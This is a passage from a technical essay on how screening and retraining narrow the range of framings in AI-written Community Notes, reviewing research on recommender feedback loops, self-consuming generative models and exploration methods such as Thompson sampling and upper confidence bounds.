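Measures based on embeddings don't require categories. They calculate how similar texts are, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. But texts on the same subject score as similar even when they say different things about it. Schaeffer and colleagues selected pairs of language model answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was still 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8,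 a threshold that earlier researchers had used as a sign of convergence. All notes on the gas-stove post would mention the same city and ordinance, so they would probably score as similar too. An operator who uses embeddings needs a baseline of notes on the same post that are known to differ in framing.

Plots of embeddings can also mislead. The two-dimensional plots that Schaeffer and colleagues checked kept only 25 to 41% of the variation, so they could make many groups look like a few.

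### Degenerate feedback loops

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when repeated exposure drives a person's interests ever further from where they started. In their model, μ_t(a) is a user's interest in item a at time t, and it can be any positive or negative number. The system shows some items, the user responds, and the response changes the user's interest. They distinguish two degrees of degeneracy, both of which must occur with probability 1:

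- **Weak degeneracy:** the distance between current and initial interests, ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, eventually exceeds any bound, though it may come back down afterwards.
- **Strong degeneracy:** the distance grows without limit and stays large.

If the system keeps showing one item forever, weak degeneracy requires only that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling, apart from a technical continuity condition. Even an interest that tends to return to zero can meet this very mild requirement, because in unlimited time a long enough run of chance moves in one direction will take it past any bound. Strong degeneracy, the runaway loop that people usually have in mind, also requires that each step has a limited size and that, once interest is high or low enough, the average step moves it further outwards by at least some fixed amount.

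Jiang and colleagues then simulated one user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps, the system served five items, and the user clicked on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% for an interest of 0 and 88% for an interest of 2. A click changed the interest by an amount δ, and ignoring the item changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ between −0.01 and 0.01. Where δ is positive, interest feeds on itself, since clicks raise interest and interest brings more clicks. Averaged over 30 runs, the five selection methods degenerated in this order:

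| Speed | Method | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | Optimal Oracle | Items with the largest δ |
| 2 | Oracle | Items with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| 3 | Thompson sampling | Items with the highest click rates, after drawing a plausible rate for each at random |
| 4 | Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items never served before, then those with a high click rate or few showings |
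| Slowest | Random | Any five items |

With every method except random selection, the served items and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

Accurate knowledge sped this up. The Oracle serves items that the user will probably click on, the clicks raise the user's interest, and the same items rank highest at the next step. A less accurate system more often serves items the user ignores. The Optimal Oracle can also select the interests that will grow fastest. If it serves an item with a δ near 0.01 at every step, interest in that item can grow by almost 50 points over the simulation. Random selection serves each item only about 250 times, so interest in it can change by at most 2.5.

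When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the Oracle's scores, degeneration sped up, but it slowed again as they added more. Without noise, the Oracle kept selecting items that had started with high interest, some of which had a small δ. A little random exploration led it to select other items, and those with a larger δ then rose to the top. Even purely random selection caused some degeneration, because every item was selected repeatedly.

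A growing pool of items helps because, if new items arrive at a steady rate, the system can limit how often it shows each one. A system that serves five items at every step from a fixed list must serve at least one item infinitely often. In simulations of 10,000 steps, random selection and UCB stopped degenerating when the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, while Thompson sampling needed linear growth. Neither oracle stopped degenerating at any growth rate tested, because neither limits how often it serves a favourite.

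A screener doesn't necessarily get this protection just because every note is new, since the items in the model can also be categories. If raters grow fond of framings rather than individual notes, the pool in the gas-stove example has three members, however many notes the generator writes.

The simulated user's reactions were also invented. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe interests directly, and the field studies they cite have mixed results on whether recommender systems narrow what people read. The feedback in Glickman and Sharot's experiments seems too weak to cause a runaway loop.

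### Narrowing with fixed tastes

Behaviour can become too uniform even if nobody's taste changes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user chose one item, guided partly by their own imperfect knowledge and partly by the item's position in a recommended list. The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who have each chosen ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 0.33.

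Similar people should choose some of the same things, so this overlap is not a problem in itself. Chaney and colleagues compared it with the overlap among the same users under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When they trained a system only once, users' choices briefly overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, then returned to that level. When they retrained it at every step, the excess overlap kept growing, without a matching increase in how much users benefited from their choices. This happened with all four standard types of recommender they tested. The users who benefited least tended to have the greatest excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

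The simulation mixed new items into every list regardless of the system's predictions, which gave these users a way out of the loop that raters of screened notes may lack.

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, started from real film ratings. In each round, their system recommended films and was refitted as though users had given exactly the ratings it predicted. Over ten rounds, the average distance between recommended films, based on 1,128 descriptive tags, fell from 6.75 to 6.30, a drop of 7% that was modest but well beyond the noise. Because the simulated users never disagreed with the model, the result applies more to an operator who substitutes predicted ratings for human ones than to one who collects real ratings.

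Noordeh and colleagues also tested whether one user could widen their own recommendations by rating films differently. Neither optimisation methods nor high ratings for films far from the user's history made much difference. A lone rater who likes partial concessions may have just as little influence if the model learns mainly from other raters.

### When the writer learns from the winners

A generator's range of framings can narrow even before anyone selects among its outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of health workers in which two-thirds of the people are nurses and nothing distinguishes them from the doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse. If people post these labels online and the developer retrains on them, the doctors disappear from the data. A model that samples its labels will call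 two-thirds of the people nurses, and the proportions stay the same. Likewise, a generator that has seen two official-source notes for every partial concession can preserve that ratio by sampling, or lose the rarer framing by always writing the most likely note.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on the drift. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k from the model, and a newly trained model's output differs from its training data by at most e on the quantity of interest. If e doesn't grow as data accumulate, the total drift from the human data never exceeds

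e · (m + k)/m

The limit is 2e if the model supplies half of the new data and 5e if it supplies 80%. If e is two percentage points, a framing's share could therefore drift by at most four points in the first case and ten in the second.

In their experiments, sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable text. They retrained the language model GPT-2 for 13 rounds, with 80% of the new data coming from the model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical limit because beam search is not guaranteed to reproduce its training data faithfully.

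Sampling no longer protects variety if the operator picks the best samples and trains on those. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this situation. A model produces K outputs, someone picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. The chance of picking output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's share by e^r(x) and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. After t rounds,

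p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x))

Small advantages therefore compound. The average reward rises and its variance falls to zero, until the model produces only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/t for departing from the original model, so the penalty weakens with every round.

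The gas-stove example shows how fast the range of framings can narrow. Suppose the generator starts by producing the three framings in equal shares, and the reward is five times the approval rate. In one run the picks follow the screener's mistaken first estimates, which never change, and in the other they follow the true rates.

| | Official source's share (screener's estimates) | Effective number | Partial concession's share (true rates) | Effective number |
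|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 3.00 | 33% | 3.00 |
| Round 1 | 48% | 2.83 | 48% | 2.85 |
| Round 3 | 73% | 2.07 | 75% | 2.04 |
| Round 5 | 87% | 1.53 | 90% | 1.44 |
| Round 10 | 98% | 1.10 | 99% | 1.05 |

One run settles on the wrong framing and the other on the right one, but the effective number falls almost identically in both. It measures how much variety the generator has lost, but not whether the remaining framing is the right one.

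The range of framings narrows faster when the screener chooses from more candidates. Suppose 1% of drafts have a framing that the screener always ranks first. After one round, that framing will make up 3% of the winners if the screener picks the best of three drafts, and 63% if it picks the best of 100, as in Supernotes.

Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator on its own curated pictures. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing only aeroplanes. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in any of the ten classes, the number of pictures in each class still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A screener could have the same effect if it gave its highest scores to the most familiar framings. When real pictures made up two-thirds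 of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

Real data may protect a model less if some of the people choosing want to distort the result. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect the model against such choices.

### The verifier decides where retraining ends

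Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study generators that learn only from outputs a separate verifier accepts. They prove for linear regression that the early rounds can improve the generator, because the verifier removes noisy examples. But in the long run, the generator converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. If the verifier is slightly biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the endpoint.

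Their experiments show both the benefit and the narrowing. An image model trained on 500 handwritten digits improved quickly over 40 rounds when it learned only from the 10% of its outputs that the verifier scored highest, but it then levelled off short of a model trained on 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier, it deteriorated badly. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the small initial dataset and partly to the verifier, which rejected a disproportionate share of the kinds of image that were harder to generate. To stop the easy digits from crowding out the rest, they had already selected the top 10% *of each digit*. An operator could similarly keep the best notes within each framing, provided that the generator still produces some of each.

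These results imply that a screener's good performance in early rounds is weak evidence about later ones. Approval may rise for five rounds because the generator is producing fewer clumsy drafts, while its notes also move towards whatever the screener scores too highly. Yi and colleagues kept their verifier fixed, whereas an operator who refits the screener on human ratings can correct its mistakes about the framings people still rate.

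### When tastes move with the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study this kind of curation when people's preferences also change. In each round, people pick the outputs they like, the model learns from those picks, and people's preferences move partway towards the model's average output. If the model learns only from its own curated outputs, the process can settle on any single output whose features differ from those of all the others, provided it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and people's preferences. People then prefer that output, but a different starting point could have led them to prefer another.

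Mixing in reference data, such as texts by human writers, can remove this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the process reaches the same end state wherever it starts. Their formula for how much is enough is extremely conservative. Even if people barely prefer one output to another, it requires more than five-sixths of the data to be reference data. With the strength of preference used in their experiments, it would allow only about one part in ten billion to come from the model.

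The experiments used image generators and simulated preferences. When the simulated user initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when the user preferred cats, cats came to dominate. The user's preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so fixed preferences would probably have had much the same effect. With 90% reference data spread evenly over the classes, the output stayed close to even whichever class the user initially preferred, as one would expect.

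In another experiment, more useful to an operator, they tried to keep each of four rare classes at 8% or more of the output. With an even mix of reference data making up half of the training set, the four classes each ended up at 5.9 to 7.7%. A mix designed to favour the rare classes met the target while making up only a third of the training set. So the choice of human-written notes in the training data can matter as much as their number, and a few dozen good partial concessions might add more variety than hundreds of additional official-source notes.

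### How varied are the drafts to begin with?

A screener can only select from the framings that the generator writes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves on open-ended tasks and that different models produce similar answers. If so, using two models to draft notes, as X's Community Writer does, may add less variety than it seems to.

In the best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their answers reportedly formed only two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues put a nearly identical request to 15 newer models and labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but many of the rarer ones came from answers that gave several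 metaphors. Among answers that gave just one, the effective number was 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, partly because nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter test, in which the original answers to a shared prompt exceeded the 0.8 threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also found changing the prompt reliably increased variety. For notes, this suggests asking the generator for each framing by name instead of drawing 100 drafts from one prompt.

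*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) later found the same effect in most of the languages it covered. Repetition within single models also appeared in a measure based on words instead of embeddings. The size of the effect depended much more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language itself.

No one seems to have published counts of framings in AI-written notes. The closest figures come from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, which compared 1,614 notes from one AI writer with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. The AI-written notes were longer (36 words on average, against 27) and relied more on established news organisations. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of the AI-written notes and 1.6% of the human-written ones. Human writers more often cited posts on X, which appeared in 18.7% of their notes and 4.2% of the AI writer's.

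These figures show a change in the type of source but not necessarily a loss of variety. The AI writer's most common source had a smaller share than the human writers' did, although X contains posts by millions of different people. The AI-written notes had also passed ClaimOpinion's check, so the comparison can't separate the writer's effect from the screener's. It covers only one AI writer over three months and doesn't track whether its notes became more alike. Li and colleagues' warning about an "optimally inoffensive" style is therefore still a prediction.

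### Could the narrowing be learning?

If raters on both sides dislike sarcastic notes, a system should stop writing them, even though its effective number of framings will then fall. The field test offers some support for the view that narrowing can reflect shared preferences. AI-written notes received a higher share of helpful ratings than human-written ones from left-leaning (80% against 68%), neutral (90% against 77%) and right-leaning raters (73% against 67%). If AI writers' style spreads because people across the spectrum prefer it, the bridging score is working as intended.

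But selection can nearly eliminate a style that raters like only slightly less than another, and few people would say that so small a preference justifies this. When the same person rated an AI-written and a human-written note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI-written note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining cases. Leaving ties aside, the formula from Ferbach and colleagues implies that the favoured of two styles would go from a 50% share to 99% after 26 rounds.

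The amount of evidence against a framing when it disappeared helps to tell the two apart. In the gas-stove example, the screener dropped partial concessions after nine successes in 20 notes. The 95% confidence interval for their success rate, about 0.26 to 0.66, includes the 0.62 estimated for official source, so the data hadn't shown that partial concessions were worse. With 90 successes in 200 notes, the interval would run from 0.38 to 0.52, and dropping them would have been reasonable. This check can still fail after unusually bad luck, since even the wider interval excludes the true rate of 0.70.

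Learning should also produce better notes. If human approval rises as variety falls, the system may be discarding weak framings. If variety keeps falling while approval stays flat, as in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, the narrowing has brought no benefit. The gas-stove screener would fail this test, since raters approve 60% of its notes in every round. Rising approval is less conclusive, because raters may have grown used to the winning framing, or the generator may be writing each framing better.

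Separate runs from different starting data provide stronger evidence. If 14 of the 20 partial concessions in the original data had happened to succeed, the screener would have sent that framing to raters first and kept ranking it highest. Two runs with the same raters would then have ended with different top framings, which learning alone can't explain. Agreement between runs is less informative, particularly if they all use the same language model and share its blind spots.

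It also matters whether the best framing varies from post to post. Suppose partial concessions work best on 60% of posts and official sources on the other 40%. A system that had learned this perfectly would use one framing per post, but its effective number of framings across all posts would be 1.96. If that number fell to 1, the system would be using the wrong framing on at least 40% of posts, even if it had correctly identified the framing that works best on average.

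## Exploration: showing raters what the screener would reject

The gas-stove screener stopped selecting partial concessions after 20 notes, so it received no more ratings for them. An operator can fix this through exploration, which means showing raters some candidates that the screener does not rank highest, to learn about them. The results depend on how the operator picks these candidates, and some standard methods would pick almost none of the ones that matter.

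### What 300 notes can reveal

Suppose raters can judge 3,000 notes in the next round. The screener fills 2,700 places with official-source notes, and the operator reserves the other 300 (10%) for notes drawn evenly from the three framings. Each note has one binary outcome, which is whether raters on both sides approve of it.

Raters see about 100 partial concession notes. With a true rate of 0.70, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 0.046, so the measured rate will usually fall between 0.61 and 0.79. On average, 70 of the 100 notes succeed. Adding these results to the original nine successes in 20 raises the screener's estimate from 0.45 to 0.66, above the 0.60 for official source. About 8% of the time, chance would leave partial concession in second place, but another round of exploration would probably correct that.

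The cost depends on whether one calculates it from the screener's estimates or from the true rates. This table compares the 300 exploratory notes with 300 official-source notes:

| Framing | Showings | Change in successes, by the screener's estimates | Change in successes, by the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official source | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing context | 100 | −8 | −5 |
| Partial concession | 100 | −17 | +10 |
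| Total | 300 | −25 | +5 |

The screener's estimates predict that exploring will lose 25 successes, but it actually gains five. An operator who used the forecast to decide whether to explore would be relying on the estimate that needs checking. Once the screener ranks partial concession first, 3,000 notes produce 2,100 successes instead of 1,800. If the screener had been right about partial concession and its true rate were 0.45, the 300 notes would have reduced the round's successes by 20, or about 1%.

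This calculation is favourable because there are only three framings. With 30, each would get ten showings, and the standard error for a rate of 0.70 would be 0.14. The calculation also treats the notes as independent. If the 100 partial concessions covered only ten posts, and outcomes on the same post had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise to 0.077. Exploring one draft on each of many posts is therefore better than exploring many drafts on a few.

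### Choosing the candidates

The simplest method is to reserve a fixed share of rating places for drafts chosen at random. The choice doesn't depend on the screener, so the screener's errors can't keep these drafts from raters. But this method keeps using ratings on hopeless drafts, and the mix raters see depends on the pool the operator draws from. If 1% of drafts are partial concessions, a random sample of 300 will include about three. The running example avoids such small samples of rare framings by drawing a framing first, then a note with that framing.

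A second method samples candidates in proportion to their exponentiated scores:

chance of showing i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ)

Here s_i is the screener's score for candidate i, and the temperature τ sets how far the choice may stray from the top score. Every candidate has some chance of being chosen, but it can be tiny. With the three first estimates as scores, partial concession gets 11% of places at τ = 0.1, 2.7% at τ = 0.05 and 0.02%, or less than one note in 3,000, at τ = 0.02. A refit that spreads the screener's scores further apart will reduce exploration in the same way, even if the operator doesn't change τ. The formula also doesn't account for how much evidence is behind a score, so a framing that scores 0.45 after 20 notes gets the same chance as one that scores 0.45 after 20,000.

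Thompson sampling uses the evidence so far to decide how often to show each framing. For each place, the system draws a plausible success rate for every framing from the range consistent with the data, then shows the framing with the highest draw. Nine successes in 20 leave a wide range for partial concession, so its draw is the highest about 8% of the time. As results arrive, the ranges narrow and the system shows poor framings less often.

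The upper confidence bound method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. With a bonus of two standard errors, the totals at the start are 0.76 for official source, 0.68 for missing context and 0.67 for partial concession. If the operator updates them after every note, the total for official source shrinks, and partial concession gets its first showing after roughly 170 notes. If the operator updates them only at the end of the round, all 3,000 places go to official source. The image-sharing platform Pinterest avoids this problem with live counts. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe a bonus of

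α / √(1 + β · impressions)

where α sets the strength of exploration and β sets how quickly the bonus fades as people see the item. The method still makes a definite choice each time, so it leaves no record of probabilities for later reweighting.

This is how 3,000 places would be divided before any of the new results came back, with Thompson sampling starting from a flat prior:

| Method | Official source | Missing context | Partial concession |
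|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% evenly among framings | 2,800 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponentiated scores, τ = 0.05 | 2,430 | 490 | 80 |
| Thompson sampling | 2,200 | 570 | 230 |
| Upper confidence bound, no live updates | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

An operator can also set quotas by grouping the drafts into clusters and guaranteeing each cluster some places. The screener then chooses only within clusters. Some recommender systems similarly reserve places for new items. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes dedicated traffic in which new items compete only with one another. Otherwise, items with long records would usually win.

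Quotas need clusters that separate framings, though they don't need calibrated uncertainty. Embeddings of notes on the same post tend to be similar whatever their framing, so automatic clustering might sort the gas-stove notes by length or wording and put partial concessions in with everything else. A new framing also has no cluster of its own at first. *Exploration on Demand* (2025), which uses clusters to widen recommendations, reports that they become most useful once there is enough interaction history to separate familiar content from under-explored content, but screeners have the least history for the framings they reject.

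Whichever method the operator uses, the exploratory draft must also pass every later filter. Gudmundsson and colleagues tracked how new content fared at each stage of Pinterest's systems. For related images, new content reached the ranking stage at about the same rate as old content but then mostly fell out of the top results. In search, the loss began earlier, at the retrieval stage. Likewise, changing how ClaimOpinion picks the Community Writer's drafts would achieve little if the Helpfulness Rejector then removed the exploratory ones.

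### What the screener has to know about its own ignorance

Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds need a measure of the screener's uncertainty, and a network's predicted probability is not one. In Supernotes, a 55% chance that a juror will approve describes how varied people's reactions are. The network could output 55% whether it was trained on thousands of similar notes or none. Sampling the jurors' ratings is therefore not Thompson sampling, although both involve random draws.

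One remedy is to train several versions of the model and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. A cheaper one is the neural linear bandit, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, built into a Google short-video platform. It takes the numbers in the network's last layer as a description φ of each case and calculates

variance of the prediction = σ² · φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ

where σ² is a noise setting and Σ adds up φφᵀ over all the training cases, plus a small constant. The variance is high when few training cases resemble the new one. Suppose the network describes an official-source note as (1, 0) and a partial concession as (0, 1). After 2,850 notes of the first kind and 20 of the second, the standard deviation is about 12 times as large for partial concessions. But if the network describes both framings as (1, 0), because it has learned to attend only to the topic,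 partial concessions will look as thoroughly tested as official sources.

Su and colleagues checked that the uncertainty measure behaved sensibly. Uncertainty was higher for newer videos (a rank correlation of −0.35 with age) and for less popular ones (−0.26), and a set of five models gave similar results. These checks are reassuring about content with few views, but they did not test whether the platform could recognise an unfamiliar style. At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues used the same method and found that the calculated uncertainty shrank as the sample used for it grew. They had to rescale the uncertainty because a change in sample size would otherwise have changed the amount of exploration.

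Refitting can make a screener more confident in rejecting candidates it has never shown to raters, as in the counterexample by Valdrighi and colleagues. Exploration that depends on the screener's scores would then nearly stop, while exploration that shows raters a fixed random share of candidates would continue as before.

### Why a hard cut-off can lock in an error

Lending research has examined exploration under selective labels most closely. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) notes that a lender who knew everyone's true chance of repaying would do best with a fixed cut-off. Problems arise when the lender has to learn those chances from its own loans.

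An example with US credit scores illustrates this. A new bank profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It starts with a cautious cut-off, observes repayment above it, fits a model to 10,000 applicants and then lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70%. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the bank's later decisions were essentially useless, and more data from above the cut-off would not have helped. More lenient first cut-offs led to nearly optimal decisions in some cases.

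Any fixed cut-off hides the outcomes of some applicants, so starting leniently does not remove the problem. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts out too strict cannot reach the best rule if its updates never accept a kind of applicant it previously rejected. Their proof also covers updates that occasionally do accept such applicants. If each of ten updates has at most a 1% chance of doing so, the lender has at least a 90% chance of still using the wrong rule after the tenth. Learning methods that change only in response to errors also keep rejecting the same kinds of applicant once they make no errors on the ones they accept.

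The theorem applies better to filters with a cut-off, such as X's rejectors, than to screeners that rank framings against one another. It also assumes that updates don't reopen rejected regions, but updating a language model on other notes might reopen them through generalisation.

To escape, the lender needs what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, one that gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. The chance can be small, and it doesn't have to be random, since accepting every hundredth applicant the lender would otherwise reject would also work. The policy can still always accept the most promising applicants. With enough data, the lender can learn the best rule by weighting each outcome according to its chance of being observed.

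*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out how long a lender should keep exploring in a simple case, where all applicants look alike and the lender learns only their shared success rate. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is a cut-off that starts lenient and tightens as evidence builds up. Once the estimated success rate falls below the cut-off, the lender stops accepting applicants for good. If the lender cares only about the average reward over an unlimited future, the best policies always keep some chance of acceptance.

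In the gas-stove example, whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the operator plans. Starting from a flat prior, nine successes in 20 leave about an 8% chance that the true rate for partial concession is above 0.60. Averaged over the posterior, knowing the true rate would add about 0.004 successes per later note. Under the same posterior, 100 showings would lose 14 or 15 successes, and the gain could make up for that loss only if at least 3,700 later notes could benefit. An operator who planned one round of 3,000 notes ahead would therefore not explore, but one who planned several rounds ahead would.

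A lender may also be unable to afford a year of heavy losses. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) criticises earlier methods for accepting too many bad cases early on. Its method divides cases into an "exploit" region, where enough outcomes are known, and an "explore" region that contains the rest. In the exploit region, a classifier must keep the share of failures among accepted cases below a strict limit. The limit across both regions is slightly looser, so the method can accept some cases from the explore region.

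For example, if 40% of 2,700 official-source notes fail, there are 1,080 failures. If the operator will tolerate an overall failure rate of 45%, raters can see up to another 245 exploratory notes, even if they all fail. Keswani and colleagues prove that their method stays within its overall limit and converges to the best classifier that does so. In tests on income and credit data, exploration reduced accuracy only slightly. But their method counts how often it has observed each combination of features, and no two notes are the same. An operator would have to count framings instead, which again requires a good clustering.

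### Experiments on large platforms

Recommender platforms have tested exploration on real users. An ordinary A/B test can miss the benefit, because both groups of users choose from the same catalogue and both models train on the same pooled data. The control group also benefits from what exploration discovers, while only the treatment group sees any weaker recommendations made in order to explore. An operator who compared two screeners while training both on all the ratings would make the same mistake.

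Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. In one group, the platform reserved places for new and little-watched videos. They counted only the positive interactions a video received after leaving the exploration programme, so the extra exposure did not directly inflate the result. The number of videos earning more than 100 of these interactions within a week rose by 119.4%, and the number earning more than 1,000 rose by 58.5%. Over three months, the number of videos passing much higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million, rose by 48 to 54%, so exploration had found future hits as well as niche videos.

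Researchers tested whether a larger catalogue matters to users by hiding a random part of it from some of them for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the effect grew over time.

Another of their experiments comes closest to retraining a screener. They trained one model only on data from an exploring system and another only on data from a system that always showed its top choices. They ran both models in the same non-exploring system, so only the training data differed. The model trained on exploration data was less uncertain and satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months. This is direct evidence that exploration can improve the next model, though for videos rather than notes.

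A milder form of exploration produced smaller gains. When the neural linear bandit ranked videos for six weeks, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. The number of videos that later passed 100 interactions rose by 5.3%.

Pinterest's results suggest that an operator should improve the model's predictions for unfamiliar content as well. For related images, the bonus based on live counts increased engagement with under-explored content by 3.1%, and the neural linear bandit added another 5.3%. Better features in the ranking model increased it by 18.5%. The comparison is rough because the percentages are sums over separate launches. One change to the ranking model was to hide items' past engagement figures at random during training, which made the model rely more on the content itself. The operator of a screener could likewise hide the source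 link in some training examples so that the model learns more from the rest of the note.

More exploration is not always better. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live test in which better targeting cut exploratory impressions by 20% while the recommendable catalogue grew by 10%. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, a little exploration sped up degeneration because it found the items that users would grow fond of fastest.

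### Exploring with comparisons

Developers who train language models on human preferences often ask raters to compare two texts instead of judging each one separately. The reward model in the 2022 DeepMind experiment learned from such comparisons, but its second batch contained only statements that the first model had selected.

Replacing just one of each participant's six statements with a random draw from the unrated candidates would have added exploration. Five of the 15 pairs, a third of the comparisons, would then have compared the random statement with a selected one.

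Random draws are inefficient if most rejected texts are poor. In the usual logistic model of preferences, if one text beats another with probability p, the information a comparison gives about the gap between them is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one text wins 95% of the time. Pairing a strong candidate with one the model is unsure about is therefore more useful than including an obvious loser. But the model has to identify those pairs, and if it is confidently wrong about partial concessions, it will skip informative comparisons. Keeping some purely random pairs guards against this.

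### What exploration costs, and whom

Exploration does less harm on Community Notes than in bank lending, where it can lose the bank money and leave a borrower in default. Notes that need more ratings appear only to contributors, as *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes, so a bad exploratory note mainly wastes raters' time. At ten ratings each, the 300 exploratory notes in the example would use 3,000 of the round's 30,000 ratings. This matters because most notes on the platform never get enough ratings for a verdict, as R Street Institute found.

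Exploration can still harm readers, because raters may approve a bad note, which then goes public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out that a note can earn helpful status and lose it later as more ratings arrive, so readers may see it in the meantime. Exploration makes this more likely if the screener had rejected the note for a good reason. An operator can reduce the risk by exploring only among drafts that pass separate evidence checks, and by letting exploration override predicted ratings but not accuracy filters. Readers are less protected if the platform previews promising notes to the public before the verdict.

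Exploration also takes ratings away from other notes. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, whereas most views come in the first hours. If 10% of ratings go to exploration and the rest arrive at a steady pace, a note needs 11% longer to collect the same number. That would add at most about an hour and 40 minutes to a 15-hour lag, and probably less because part of the lag passes before anyone writes a note. Exploring only on slow-moving posts would avoid the delay, but the results might not hold for breaking news.

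Readers lose more if the exploratory note replaces a better one on the same post. If X instead used the Community Writer's occasional second note for a draft that the Helpfulness Rejector had rejected, readers could still get the first note, although the two would compete for ratings.

The loss of raters' patience may be the hardest downside of exploration to measure. People who see many poor notes might rate less often or judge the other notes by a different standard. In group deliberation, the raters are also the people the system is supposed to serve, so showing them bad statements directly makes the system worse for its users.

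Stopping rules reduce these downsides of exploration. Pinterest stops exploring an item once it has enough engagement to no longer need exploration, or once even an optimistic estimate of its engagement rate falls below a threshold. If partial concessions really succeeded 45% of the time, 100 new notes would lower the upper bound on their success rate to about 54%, and the operator could stop showing them in large numbers. It would still be worth showing a few each round in case raters' tastes changed.

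### Randomising the raters instead

Community Notes already uses random sampling, but of people rather than notes. Contributors can rate any note they come across, and those who choose to rate a particular note may not be typical. X also asks for ratings through notifications and a special feed. *Needs Your Help ranking*, a 2024 copy of the official Community Notes guide, describes this feed as a tab with ten posts whose notes need more ratings. Only contributors can see the tab, which is meant to make people with diverse perspectives more likely to rate each note.

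*Gaming Consensus* (2026), a collaboration between Stanford University and the Community Notes team, describes a safeguard that uses these requests. The system recalculates a note's score using only solicited ratings. If the result differs from the ordinary score by more than a set amount, the note cannot earn helpful status. X runs this check on the live platform to make coordinated rating harder.

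Solicited ratings would make better training data for a screener than volunteered ones. Suppose 60% of all contributors would approve a note, but its supporters are keener to rate it, so 75% of the volunteered ratings are favourable. If a random sample of contributors were asked instead, about 60% of their ratings would be favourable, provided that those who ignored the request had similar opinions to those who answered. A feed that aims for diverse perspectives does not choose contributors quite at random, so the operator would need to know how it chose whom to ask.

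Even a perfectly random panel of raters could rate only the notes that the Community Writer submits. To learn how raters would judge the discarded drafts, X would have to put some of them into the same feed.

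## Inverse-propensity weighting and its limits

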